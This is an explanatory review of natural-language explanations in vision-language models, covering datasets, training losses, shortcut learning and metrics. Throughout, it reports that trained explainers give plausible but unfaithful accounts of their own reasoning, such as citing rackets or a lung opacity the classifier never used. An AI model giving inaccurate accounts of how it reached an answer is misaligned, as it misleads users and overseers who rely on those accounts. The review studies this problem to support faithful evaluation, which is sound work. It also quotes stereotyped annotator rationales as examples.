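# Unfaithful natural-language explanations in vision-language models and the shortcuts that trained explainers learn

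## What vision-language explanation models do and what faithfulness means

A vision-language model takes in an image and some text, usually a question, and returns an answer. Some also return a sentence giving a reason for the answer, which researchers call a natural-language explanation (NLE). In *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues (2021) gave four such models a photograph of people on a tennis court and the question "What sport are they playing?" Two of the four explained the correct answer, "tennis", with the same sentence, "they are holding tennis rackets".

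Other methods explain an image model's output by highlighting the regions of the picture that mattered most to it. Anybody can read a sentence, and a sentence can express a step of reasoning (he is sad, and sad people drink) that highlighting cannot. It also suggests that the rackets led the system to answer "tennis". Whether that is true depends a good deal on how the system learned to explain. Most systems of this kind learned to reproduce human rationales, which are explanations that people wrote for correct answers.

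### From bird descriptions to human rationales

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built the first deep network that justified an image classification in a sentence. It named a bird's species, out of 200 from North America, and the features that identify it, such as a western grebe's long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye. No collection of human explanations for images existed yet, so the network learned from plain descriptions of birds, which can easily leave out the features that distinguish one species from another. To compensate, Hendricks and colleagues used a second network to estimate the probability of each species from the generated sentence alone, and gave the first network a larger reward when the correct species had a higher probability.

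This encourages sentences that mention features that fit the species, but it doesn't tie them to whatever the classifier used, as Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged. They distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a network arrived at its output (a certain filter had a high activation), from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output (the bird has red eyes). They chose justification, arguing that people without knowledge of computer vision may find it more useful.

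Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Attentive Explanations*, made the same choice for their text and warned that it may not directly reflect the model's decision process. But they changed the training data by paying people to write explanations. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), an expanded version of the work, presented two datasets of these explanations, VQA-X and ACT-X.

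VQA-X takes its questions from VQA, a large collection of questions about everyday photographs. Park and colleagues wanted questions whose answers need explaining, unlike the colour of a banana, so they favoured those that a person would have to be at least nine years old to answer. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. These pairs can be used to check whether an explanation follows the image or only the type of question. Annotators saw the image, question and answer, and wrote what should come after "because". For ACT-X, which shows people doing one of 397 activities, they completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", with the true activity already filled in. They had to use at least ten words and avoid naming the activity.

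The Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) dataset uses stills from films. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *From Recognition to Cognition*, showed each still to crowd workers, who wrote a question about it, the answer and a rationale. VCR began as a multiple-choice test in which the system picks one of four answers and, if that answer is correct, one of four rationales. Kayser and colleagues later turned it into a task in which the system writes the rationale.

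Each item in e-SNLI-VE pairs a photograph with a statement, and the system has to classify the statement as true given the photograph (entailment), false (contradiction) or undecided (neutral). Most of the explanations come from a text-only dataset, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), whose annotators were given the correct label and asked to explain the relation between two sentences. The first sentence was always a photograph's caption. e-SNLI-VE replaces the caption with the photograph itself, so most of its explanations were written by people who never saw the image. Kayser and colleagues filtered out many of the explanations that no longer fitted, and had workers who could see the image write new ones for the neutral items in the validation and test sets. An earlier dataset, also called *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), uses largely the same sources but leaves the neutral labels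 in its training set uncorrected.

| Dataset | Task | Images | Items | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | Answer a question about a photograph | 28,180 | 32,886 | 41,817 |
| ACT-X | Name the activity in a photograph | 18,030 | 18,030 | 54,090 |
| VCR | Answer a common-sense question about a film still | about 110,000 | about 290,000 | about 290,000 |
| e-SNLI-VE (2021) | Judge a statement against a photograph | 31,783 | 430,796 | over 430,000 |

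In all four datasets, annotators explain why a correct answer is correct. They wrote these rationales before any model was trained on them, so the rationales cannot explain why a particular model gave that answer.

By 2021 several groups had trained explaining systems on such data, but each had evaluated its own system differently. The e-ViL benchmark evaluated four of these systems the same way on VQA-X, VCR and e-SNLI-VE. Human raters judged whether the explanation justified the answer, given the image and the question. These ratings still measured justification in the 2016 sense. Kayser and colleagues listed faithfulness, meaning whether explanations reflect the model's own reasoning, among the things future work would have to address.

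### How a two-module model works

The four systems share a scheme that Kayser and colleagues describe with two functions. Given an image $V$ and a text $L$, a task model $M_T$ produces the answer, $M_T(V, L) = a$. An explainer $M_E$ produces the explanation, $M_E(V, L) = e$, which should justify how $V$ and $L$ lead to $a$. Read literally, this definition requires the explanation to connect the input with the answer, but it doesn't require that connection to be the one $M_T$ made.

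A system built this way is a two-module model, in which the task model answers first and passes information to a separate explainer. Kayser and colleagues' own e-UG, the best performer of the four, works as follows on the tennis photograph.

1. An object detector picks out regions of the photograph (a person, perhaps a racket, perhaps part of the net) and turns each region into a list of numbers.
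2. UNITER, a network pretrained on images paired with text, takes these lists together with the words of the question. It computes a new list of numbers, called features, for every region and every word, each one adjusted to everything else in the input.
3. An output layer converts UNITER's features into scores for the possible answers, of which VQA-X has 3,129. "Tennis" comes out on top.
4. GPT-2, a text-generating network, receives UNITER's features, the question as text, and the predicted answer as text. It generates the explanation piece by piece, always taking the most probable next piece.

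During training, GPT-2 learns to reproduce the human rationale for the correct answer. Kayser and colleagues add the answer error and the explanation error, $\mathcal{L}_T + \mathcal{L}_E$, and use the explanation error to adjust both UNITER and GPT-2.

In the fourth step, GPT-2 receives the features, the question and the answer, but only the features carry any information about how the answer was produced. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) points out that the question and answer are redundant, since UNITER has already processed the question and a single layer is enough to read the answer off its features. But this redundant text is also the easiest input to use. Someone who hears only "What sport are they playing?" and "tennis" can immediately think of rackets, and the explanation error $\mathcal{L}_E$ is just as low for a sentence about rackets that GPT-2 derived from the text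 as for one it derived from the features.

In a joint model, such as *NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022), one network generates the answer and the explanation as a single text sequence. Each word of the explanation therefore depends on the answer and on the same image features as the answer.

### What text-generation metrics compare

Researchers need some cheap way to score thousands of generated explanations, and they have mostly used text-generation metrics. These take a generated sentence and one or more sentences written by people, and return a number for how closely they resemble each other. The metrics differ in what they accept as resemblance:

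- BLEU counts how many of the generated words and short word sequences also occur in the human sentence.
- METEOR matches single words, but it accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word, and it also counts how much of the human sentence the generated one covers.
- CIDEr counts shared word sequences and gives more weight to the ones that are rare in the dataset.
- BERTScore needs no exact matches. A language model (BERT) turns every word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and the metric measures how similar the lists are.

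The human rationale for the tennis photograph is "they are holding tennis rackets inside the court". All five words of e-UG's explanation appear in it in the same order, so the explanation loses BLEU points only for being short. The BLEU calculation uses neither the photograph nor anything that happened inside UNITER.

The metrics are unreliable even as measures of an explanation's quality. Kayser and colleagues give the example of a girl who is happy "because she has a big smile on her face" or "because her team just scored a goal". Both explanations may be correct, but they share few words. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for their task. Their model scored 22.40, almost the same as the 22.51 they got by comparing annotators with one another. But when they read the first hundred test items, they found that about a third of the model's explanations were correct among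 those where it had predicted the right label.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A better metric of resemblance would still not show what led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Earlier work often conflated the two, but an explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator trained on human explanations, for which they write that plausibility dominates and "there is no faithfulness guarantee".

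Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that the model never used. They think this may be the worst case. A judge would at least be wary of an explanation that sounded absurd.

The definitions imply two rules for testing faithfulness. First, a test should not rely on human ratings of explanations. These cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Second, a test should not depend on whether the model answered correctly, because a faithful explanation would also describe how the model reached a wrong answer. The e-ViL benchmark breaks both rules, which is reasonable for a benchmark of justification. Its raters judge explanations only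 where the model answered correctly, and its overall score gives no credit to explanations of wrong answers.

The tennis photograph shows that an explanation can have one property without the other. "They are holding tennis rackets" is true, and the raters found it convincing. Ambsdorf uses the same photograph to compare two attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of the image contributed to an output. The map for the answer highlights the people and their surroundings, especially the net, while the map for the explanation highlights only the rackets. He interprets this to mean that the system answered "tennis" based on the people and the scene, then produced a sentence about rackets. A user would believe that the rackets were the main evidence, but the system might well have answered "tennis" without any rackets in the image.

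This claim is tentative because it rests on one photograph, chosen as an illustration, and assumes that the attribution maps are accurate. Ambsdorf did not paint over the rackets to see whether the answer changed. The example still makes the point about definitions, because a reader cannot tell from the sentence or the photograph which of the two accounts is right.

An explanation can also be partly faithful. The rackets may have contributed something to the answer and the net more, in which case the sentence is a partial account. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation is partial, because it approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. A counter-example can therefore be found for any method, and they consider it unproductive to keep looking for them to prove methods unfaithful. They would rather ask how faithful a method is,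 for which models, tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. For example, an explainer could be reliable about sports but very unreliable about people's moods. They left the question of how to measure degrees of faithfulness as an open challenge.

### Shortcuts

A model can also base its answer on something that no human explanation would mention. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Every such rule relies on a statistical regularity in the training data that gives good scores without the intended reasoning, and the word "shortcut" commonly refers to the regularity too.

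Common examples come from visual question answering. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model can learn to answer "yellow" whenever a question is about a banana's colour. *Language bias in Visual Question Answering* (2021), a survey of the problem, describes models that still tend to answer "yellow" when the banana in the picture is unripe and green. Sammani and colleagues add the example of a model that always answers "green" when the question is about the colour of grass, even if the grass in the picture is grey. On a test set where most bananas are yellow and most grass is green, neither shortcut lowers the model's accuracy much.

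According to *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models* (2018), a model that never receives the image answers about 48% of the questions in the original VQA validation set correctly. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) rebalanced the dataset to make guessing without the image harder. Answers such as "tennis" and "baseball" now make up a smaller share of the answers to "what sport" questions. The imageless model still gets about 43% on the new version. Some of its correct answers are lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, but on a random sample of 200 questions, 88% of its answers were at least plausible. For example, when asked what a girl has on her face, it might answer "sunglasses" when the correct answer is "nothing".

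*Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the field, includes a test of this kind on the tennis question. A leading model had to identify which of seven common sports a photograph showed, given one of three wordings: "What are they doing?", "What are they playing?" or "What sport are they playing?" Accuracy rose dramatically from the first wording to the second, and rose again with the third. The reviewers conclude that such systems depend too much on cues in the question. They are probably right, but part of the gain is legitimate because "What are they doing?" has reasonable answers other than the name of a sport.

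If a model relies on the question's wording, a faithful explanation of its answer "tennis" would have to include something like "because the question contains the word 'sport', and the answer to such questions is often tennis". Raters would hardly accept that as a justification. An explainer trained on human rationales is also unlikely to produce it, since an annotator asked to justify "tennis" from a photograph has no reason to write it.

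## How training on human rationales teaches shortcuts

Explainers of this kind learn to predict human rationales word by word. Given its inputs and the beginning of a rationale, the explainer assigns a probability to every possible next word. The explanation error $\mathcal{L}_E$ is larger when the explainer assigns a lower probability to the word the annotator wrote. This error does not depend on why the task model gave its answer.

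### What the training loss rewards

The error is the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for text generators:

$$\mathcal{L}_E = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}, h, L, a^*)$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the words of the human rationale and $w_{<t}$ are the words before position $t$. The explainer's inputs are the task model's features $h$, the question $L$ and the correct answer $a^*$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the explainer gives to a word with its current parameters $\theta$. A word with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a word with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. Sammani and colleagues train NLX-GPT with the same loss but also sum over the words of the answer, because one network generates both the answer and the rationale.

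Multiplying the word probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence $e$, so the loss is simply $-\log p_\theta(e \mid h, L, a^*)$. Different annotators would write different rationales for the same item. If $p^*$ is the distribution of those rationales and $x$ stands for all the inputs, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim p^*}\left[-\log p_\theta(e \mid x)\right] = H\left(p^*(\cdot \mid x)\right) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p^*(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

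The first term, the entropy, measures how much human rationales vary, and no explainer can change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the explainer's distribution is from the annotators' and is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible explainer therefore reproduces the distribution of human rationales given its inputs.

Suppose that these inputs include the image $V$ itself. The annotators wrote their rationales from the image, the question and the answer, and they never saw the task model. Once those three are known, its features carry no further information about what an annotator would write:

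$$p^*(e \mid V, L, a^*, h) = p^*(e \mid V, L, a^*)$$

Two task models might both answer "tennis", one because of the rackets and the other because of the net. The training target in both cases is the annotator's sentence about rackets, so the explainer that best matches it would give both models the same explanation.

The explainer in RVT, one of the four systems that Kayser and colleagues compared, receives the question, the answer and a list of objects detected in the image, but no features from the task model. If a different task model gave the same answers, the explanations would be the same.

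The argument is weaker for other systems because it describes the best explainer that unlimited data could produce, and VQA-X has only 29,500 training items. Many explainers would fit so few examples about equally well, and some might use the task model's features in a way that happens to reflect how that model reached its answer, though the loss gives no reason to expect this.

In e-UG, GPT-2 receives information about the image only through the task model's features. The best it can do is $p^*(e \mid h, L, a^*)$, an average over all the images that would have produced the same features. If the features contained no trace of the rackets, GPT-2 could mention rackets only by guessing. Two task models that give the same answers could get different explanations because their features preserve different parts of the image. But the features can also preserve details that played no part in the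 answer. If they contain both the rackets and the net, the loss still favours mentioning the one that annotators mention.

Training the two modules together means that the explanation error changes the task model too. Kayser and colleagues found that joint training raised one system's accuracy on VCR from 35.7% to 48.9%, although e-UG never gained more than half a point. The first system's task model may have started to use more of the evidence that annotators write about, which would make its explanations more faithful, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show that this happened.

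### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A training set contains 100 items with the answer "surfing". For 80 of them, annotators wrote nearly the same rationale, "she is riding a wave on a surfboard", and these 80 are treated as identical. The other 20 each have a different rationale that depends on the picture, such as one about a dog on a surfboard. The table gives the average loss of four explainers.

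| Explainer (invented numbers) | Probability of the common sentence | Probability of each rare sentence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers 1,000 sentences equally likely | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Ignores the image but knows the usual rationales for "surfing" | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| Predicts from the image exactly what the annotator wrote | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Usually gives the task model's real reason, "there are waves" | 0.08 | 0.001 | 3.40 |

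The explainer that ignores the image has a loss of $-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.01) \approx 1.10$. Learning which sentences go with "surfing" has removed 84% of the initial loss. The rest is harder to remove because the explainer would have to recognise 20 unusual pictures, with one example of each to learn from. If it always outputs its most probable sentence, it will write about a woman riding a wave for all 100 images and match the annotator on 80 of them.

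The loss still rewards using the image, and an explainer with enough data would bring it closer to zero. The last row shows a different problem. The task model answers "surfing" whenever it detects waves, and the explainer reports this with probability 0.9, in a sentence that no annotator wrote. Its loss is three times that of the explainer that ignores the image, so training would steer it away from the accurate explanation and towards one that cites the surfboard.

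### Explaining wrong answers

Sammani and colleagues point out that the explainer is trained on correct answers but in use has to explain whatever the task model predicts. e-UG, for example, answered 19.5% of VQA-X questions and 30.2% of VCR questions incorrectly.

Annotators justified only correct answers, so the loss doesn't determine what an explainer should write when the answer is wrong. The explainer can only generalise from items where the same answer was right. It will therefore tend to give the reasons a person would give if the answer were correct.

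Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, give an example from NLX-GPT. The question was "is the toilet clean?" and the annotators had answered yes, because there was no dirt or marks on the inside or outside. NLX-GPT answered "no because there is dirt all over the seat". It could have produced this same sentence in two ways. It may have mistaken a shadow for dirt, in which case the explanation is a faithful account of a mistake, or it may have answered "no" for some unrelated reason and then added what people usually write about dirty toilets.

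A user who can see the image can reject a bad explanation. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) considers users who can't see it, such as blind users of a visual assistant. In its example, a vision-language model wrongly answers "Noon" to the question "What period of the day does this photo reflect?" The model's explanation refers to a clock on the building and to lighting and shadows. A correct answer could be justified in the same way, so someone who can't see the photo can't tell that this one is wrong.

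Collecting more rationales would not easily solve this. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) note in *WeNLEX*, a paper on explaining chest X-ray classifiers, that this would require a rationale for every combination of correct and incorrect predictions, and these combinations differ from model to model. They also argue that explanations of errors are crucial for debugging, and that errors are the clearest case of a model reasoning differently from people. An annotator could not write an accurate rationale for a model's error without already knowing why the model made it.

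### Regularities in the rationales

The more predictable the rationales are, the more an explainer can achieve without the image or the task model's reasoning. Rationales in VQA-X are often very predictable. "Because there is a bed in the room" will suit most questions to which a bedroom is the answer, whatever the photograph looks like. Kayser and colleagues consider many of the rationales trivial, and the surfing example above adapts one of theirs. They point out that a standard sentence about a person on a surfboard fails when the photograph shows a dog surfing. They also trained GPT-2 on questions and answers alone, and it came so close to RVT on text-generation metrics that they concluded RVT learns its explanations mostly from spurious correlations.

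The rationales in e-SNLI are predictable in form. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019) lists templates that match most of them, although nobody had asked the annotators to use any. Entailment rationales often have the form "X is a type of Y", "X implies Y" or "if X, then Y". One of the neutral templates is "Just because X doesn't mean Y". An explainer that receives the label as input can therefore choose a template from the label alone. The statement it has to judge supplies either X or Y, so it needs the image only for the other.

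For contradictions, the generated explanations often take the form "cannot be X and Y at the same time". In one item, the photograph shows people at a construction site and the statement is "The people are flying kites at the beach." The human rationale is that a construction site is different from a beach. The four systems in *e-ViL* produced these explanations:

- "People can't be riding kites while they are flying kites."
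- "People cannot be flying and flying at the same time."
- "People cannot be walking and flying kites at the same time."
- "People cannot be flying kites while they are standing on a street."

The last explanation is e-UG's, and Kayser and colleagues consider it the only one that describes the image accurately and justifies the answer. That judgment is generous, since people can fly kites in a street. The contradiction is between the street and the beach, and e-UG's sentence doesn't mention the beach. All four systems learned the template better than how to fill it in. Raters marked 12.8% of the generated explanations on e-SNLI-VE as nonsensical, compared with 7.4% on VQA-X. One example is "a man cannot be a man", which uses the same word in both places in the template.

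Stronger models fill the template with sensible content, but they seem to use it even more than people do. Plüster and colleagues show nine e-SNLI-VE items from the start of their user study, which they did not select by hand. Their model OFA-X explains all three contradictions among them with the template (two dogs "cannot be walking and drowned at the same time"), while only one of the three human rationales uses it. Three items are very few, but this is what one would expect of a system that outputs the likeliest sentence, since it would nearly always use a form that annotators use often.

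The template of an explanation also reveals the label. The 2020 paper *e-SNLI-VE* describes a system that generates an explanation and then predicts the label from it. The second component recognised "Students cannot be playing soccer and baseball at the same time" as a contradiction by the way the sentence was composed. In another example, it correctly predicted "neutral" from an irrelevant explanation that had the structure of a neutral rationale. So an explanation can fit its label perfectly and contain no usable evidence from the image.

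#### Explanations carried over from text

Some of the rationales that e-SNLI-VE took from e-SNLI make little sense for a photograph. One picture shows a mother with a baby, but its rationale is only a comparison of two sentences, in which the caption's description of her "is the same as" the one in the statement.

Kayser and colleagues judged 36% of the carried-over explanations in a sample of 535 items to be bad. They then removed items whose explanations contained words such as "synonym" or "rephrasing", items whose caption and statement were almost identical, and items whose labels looked wrong or uncertain. After this filtering, 25% of all explanations and 32% of those for neutral items were still bad. An explanation counted as bad whenever the label was wrong, so these figures include some label errors. About 10% of the explanations had already been wrong in the original text dataset.

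Even the annotators who wrote good rationales knew only what the caption mentioned, so nothing else in the photograph could influence what they wrote. Training an explainer to reproduce their sentences therefore does little to teach it to use the rest of the photograph.

#### Lung opacity in chest X-rays

MIMIC-NLE is a dataset of 38,003 pairs of chest X-rays and explanations, with the explanations extracted automatically from radiologists' reports. Each explanation justifies one or more diagnoses, usually by naming visible evidence. According to Rio-Torto and colleagues, around 77% of the explanations mention lung opacity (an area that looks whiter than it should). An explainer that always mentioned lung opacity would agree with most of these explanations without using the X-ray. When Rio-Torto and colleagues scored the evidence in generated explanations, they replaced plain accuracy with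 a score that gives each kind of evidence equal weight.

They also describe a case in which the radiologist's explanation mentions a lung opacity that the classifier did not detect. They argue that the generated explanation should leave out the opacity, since it is supposed to explain the classifier. Training on the radiologist's sentence rewards including it. This case corresponds to the last row of the surfing table, but in a medical setting, where a doctor might take the sentence as confirmation that the software had found the opacity.

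#### Social stereotypes

Annotators also put their assumptions about people into their rationales. Plüster and colleagues selected three examples from the e-SNLI-VE validation set. In one, the label "entailment" implies that a rally driver in a helmet is a man, although the photograph doesn't show the driver's gender. In another, the annotator wrote of a woman that "she does not appear to be strong enough for the job". The third rationale, "A woman cannot be both Asian and blonde", is false but fits the template for contradictions. An explainer that has learned to put two descriptions into this template may well produce similar sentences.

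Plüster and colleagues warn that models trained on such data learn to reproduce the stereotypes. They gave only three illustrative examples and did not measure how often OFA-X does this, so the size of the problem is unknown. Still, explanations learned from annotators are a poor tool for detecting prejudice in a model. A sexist explanation may reflect the annotators' stereotypes even when the task model based its answer on something harmless. A task model that relies on a person's gender may also get an innocent explanation, because annotators rarely admit to such reasons.

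### When the explanation repeats the answer

The most extreme shortcut is to combine the question and the answer into a sentence. Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Uni-NLX*, trained one model on seven explanation datasets totaling about a million items. Every item has the form "question, the answer is..., because...", and training again uses the cross-entropy loss. They mention "collapse cases" only in passing in the main text and describe them in the supplement as "shortcut learning".

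For some question-answering tasks, including A-OKVQA and VQA-ParaX, the model's explanation just combines the question and the answer. When asked what is on the table, the model answers "cake" and explains that "there is cake on the table". It also says that hills are made of sand "because the hills are made of sand". Sammani and Deligiannis found that heatmaps of the model's attention looked the same for different questions about the same photograph. They took this as further evidence that the model doesn't reason properly about its answers. Models trained separately on A-OKVQA or VQA-ParaX had the same problem, so combining the seven datasets did not cause it.

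The supplement gives examples but no count, so it's unclear whether this happens in 5% of cases or in most. The heatmaps used for comparison are also weaker evidence than the sentences, because they show attention during the answer, not during the explanation, and attention is only a rough guide to what a network used. The sentences can be judged as written. "There is cake on the table" may be true, but it gives no reason for the answer, and a system could write it without the photograph. NLX-GPT occasionally did something similar on VQA-X. Asked whether a woman was looking at the camera, it wrongly answered "no because she is not looking at the camera".

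For VQA-ParaX, the training data probably account for much of a model's tendency to restate the answer. Sammani and Deligiannis made this dataset by giving ChatGPT detailed descriptions of photographs, but not the photographs themselves, and asking it to write questions, answers and explanations. The instructions ruled out trivial explanations, such as explaining that a tennis ball is "above her head" by saying that there is a tennis ball above the woman's head. But in one of the samples in the supplement, the question is what colour the sky is, the answer is "light blue" and the explanation is that "the sky in the scene is light blue with no clouds". Several others are much the same, so a model that learns to restate the answer is fitting its training data quite well.

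In an earlier version of the instructions, Sammani and Deligiannis asked ChatGPT to explain the answer. They report that in most cases it wrote things like "the text describes that...", which they considered trivial, so they asked for "more information about the answer" instead. But ChatGPT had taken its answers from a text, so the rejected sentences were probably closer to faithful explanations than the ones that went into the dataset.

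By design, the explanations in ImageNetX, the other new dataset, depend on the image only through its category. ChatGPT wrote 50 general descriptions for each of 1,000 object categories, and each description became the explanation for three training images of that category. One explanation includes a bald eagle's maximum wingspan (7 feet) and weight (14 pounds), neither of which can be determined from the photograph.

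*Uni-NLX* says in a footnote that its "explanations" are supplementary information about the predicted outcome, not accounts of the model's decision process. This is a fair description of what the training produces. Later, however, Sammani and Deligiannis write that the generated text provides fine-grained concepts "which influenced the prediction", such as a bird's red breast. Since the model's own developers describe its output this way, users can hardly be expected to keep the footnote's distinction in mind.

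### Do supervised explanations reflect the annotators?

Two years later, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) made a much broader criticism in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*. They call existing natural-language explanations unfaithful because a text generator learns them from annotated datasets, "leading them to reflect what annotators desire". This criticism covers all earlier methods that learn from pairs of predictions and explanations, including their own. They cite the 2023 results as a second problem, which they now call "shortcut bias", and say it makes explanations meaningless even when they achieve the best text-generation scores. Rio-Torto and colleagues make the same criticism of supervised training in medicine, and add that such training relies on the assumption that the model reasons similarly to the annotators.

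The derivation from the loss supports most of this. A perfectly trained explainer reproduces annotators' sentences, and the task model's reasons are not part of its target. But the argument does not show that the explanations must be unfaithful. If a model answers "tennis" because of the rackets, an explainer that imitates people will explain that answer faithfully. Supervised training does nothing to encourage faithfulness where the model's reasons differ from the annotators'. Sammani and Deligiannis use the criticism to motivate a new method that needs no human rationales, but they do not measure how often the reasons differ.

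Part of the criticism concerns the separate text generator, so it doesn't apply to joint models such as NLX-GPT, which generate the answer and the explanation in one network. Sammani and colleagues argued in 2022 that this design connects the explanation to the reasoning behind the answer. Both have access to the same internal features, but the network can use different features for each, and the loss still scores the explanation's words against the annotator's.

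### What better pretraining and richer data change

A more optimistic view is that these shortcuts are mostly a symptom of small datasets and weak image understanding. Sammani and colleagues suggest that a model that understands images poorly is more likely to learn correlations in the rationale data. They therefore trained NLX-GPT to caption many images before training it on rationales. This improved its text-generation scores on VQA-X (CIDEr rose from 89.2 to 97.2), and in the examples they show, its attention while answering was better placed. On e-SNLI-VE, however, they found that the pretraining did not help the model generalise, so they added a component that detects objects and attributes in the image and passes them on as words.

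Plüster and colleagues took the idea further with OFA-X, a network that had already learned many tasks, such as detecting objects, filling in missing parts of images and answering questions, before they trained it on rationales. Raters judged 10.8% of its explanations to be untrue to the image, compared with 15.9% for e-UG in the earlier study. On e-SNLI-VE, they rated its explanations slightly higher than the human ones. Training on VQA-X, e-SNLI-VE and VCR together raised the ratings on VCR from 68.9 to 77.3 but lowered them on e-SNLI-VE and reduced accuracy on VCR by nine points.

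Better image understanding and more varied rationales can reduce one kind of shortcut. A model that understands images better is less likely to write about a woman when the picture shows a dog, and more varied rationales make it harder to guess the explanation from the answer. More data does not remove a shortcut that the data contain, as Uni-NLX's million items show. The training target also stays the same. Better image understanding brings the explainer closer to $p^*(e \mid V, L, a^*)$, the distribution of what people would write, which does not depend on the task model.

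Plüster and colleagues acknowledge that ratings like theirs measure how persuasive an explanation is. They write that the field should prioritize measures of faithfulness, especially now that generated explanations are as persuasive as human ones. In the surfing example, perfect image understanding could reduce the loss from 1.10 to zero, but a task model that answered "surfing" because of the waves would still get an explanation about a surfboard.

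## What text-generation metrics and human ratings reward

An explainer that has only learned which sentences go with which answers can score well on text-generation metrics. A simple first check is to train a blind baseline, a second explainer without the image or the task model's features, and score it and the full explainer on the same items. If the full explainer barely beats the baseline, its score is not evidence that it used anything but text.

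### Scores without the image

The GPT-2 that Kayser and colleagues trained on questions and answers alone, in *e-ViL*, is a baseline of this kind. The table compares its scores with those of RVT and e-UG. (BLEU-4 is the version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to four words.)

| Dataset | Metric | Question and answer only | RVT | e-UG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI-VE | BLEU-4 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
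| | METEOR | 18.7 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| | CIDEr | 80.4 | 81.7 | 85.9 |
| | BERTScore | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| VCR | BLEU-4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| | METEOR | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| | CIDEr | 30.6 | 30.1 | 32.7 |
| | BERTScore | 78.9 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| VQA-X | BLEU-4 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 23.2 |
| | METEOR | 18.6 | 19.2 | 22.1 |
| | CIDEr | 49.9 | 52.5 | 74.1 |
| | BERTScore | 85.3 | 85.7 | 87.0 |

On e-SNLI-VE, all three have BLEU-4 scores within 0.1 points of each other. On VCR, the blind baseline ties with RVT on most metrics and has a slightly higher CIDEr score. The benchmark's other two systems, PJ-X and FME, received image features, but their BLEU-4 scores on e-SNLI-VE were only 7.3 and 8.2. Both generate text with an LSTM, an older kind of network than GPT-2, so a better text generator apparently raised BLEU-4 more than access to the image did.

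"Blind" is a slight exaggeration, because an answer such as "tennis" contains information about the image. This is still the right comparison for an explainer, since a user already has the answer and wants to know what the explanation adds.

A near tie may occur because the full explainer makes little use of the image or because the metric does not reflect that use. The first cause is likely for RVT, which receives only a list of objects. The second seems to apply to e-UG on e-SNLI-VE, where human raters gave its explanations 68.9 points out of 100 and RVT's 59.4, although the two have the same BLEU-4 score.

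e-UG has a clear lead over the blind baseline only on VQA-X, which suggests that the task model's features help there. A later attempt to reproduce e-UG casts doubt even on this.

### Removing e-UG's inputs

Ambsdorf trained six versions of e-UG that differ only in the explainer's input. He built them mainly to compare their attributions, but he also scored their explanations.

| What the explainer receives | METEOR on VQA-X | METEOR on e-SNLI-VE |
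|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer (full e-UG) | 20.56 | 19.24 |
| Features and answer | 20.93 | 19.33 |
| Features and question | 22.10 | 19.58 |
| Features only | 20.66 | 19.39 |
| Question and answer only | 21.63 | 19.15 |
| Answer only | 17.97 | 8.75 |

Without any features from the task model, the explainer got a METEOR score of 21.63 on VQA-X, about a point more than the full model. This gap doesn't mean that the features do harm, because Ambsdorf's full e-UG scored 1.5 points below the 22.1 in *e-ViL*, and he suggests that a different random starting point or different training settings could account for that shortfall. The explainer that received only features also did about as well as the full model. Either the features or the text alone is enough for a normal METEOR score, so the score can't be used to tell which of them the full e-UG relies on.

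The version with only the question and the answer has the same inputs as the blind baseline in *e-ViL*, but it scored 21.63 on METEOR for VQA-X, against 18.6 for that baseline. Its BLEU-4 score was 21.9, against 17.3 for that baseline and 20.9 for Ambsdorf's full model. Much of e-UG's apparent lead on VQA-X may therefore come from how the explainers were trained, since the *e-ViL* experiments used different learning rates for RVT and e-UG, for example. A blind baseline is informative only if it gets the same training as the full model, and comparing against a number copied from another paper could make a model look several points better than it is.

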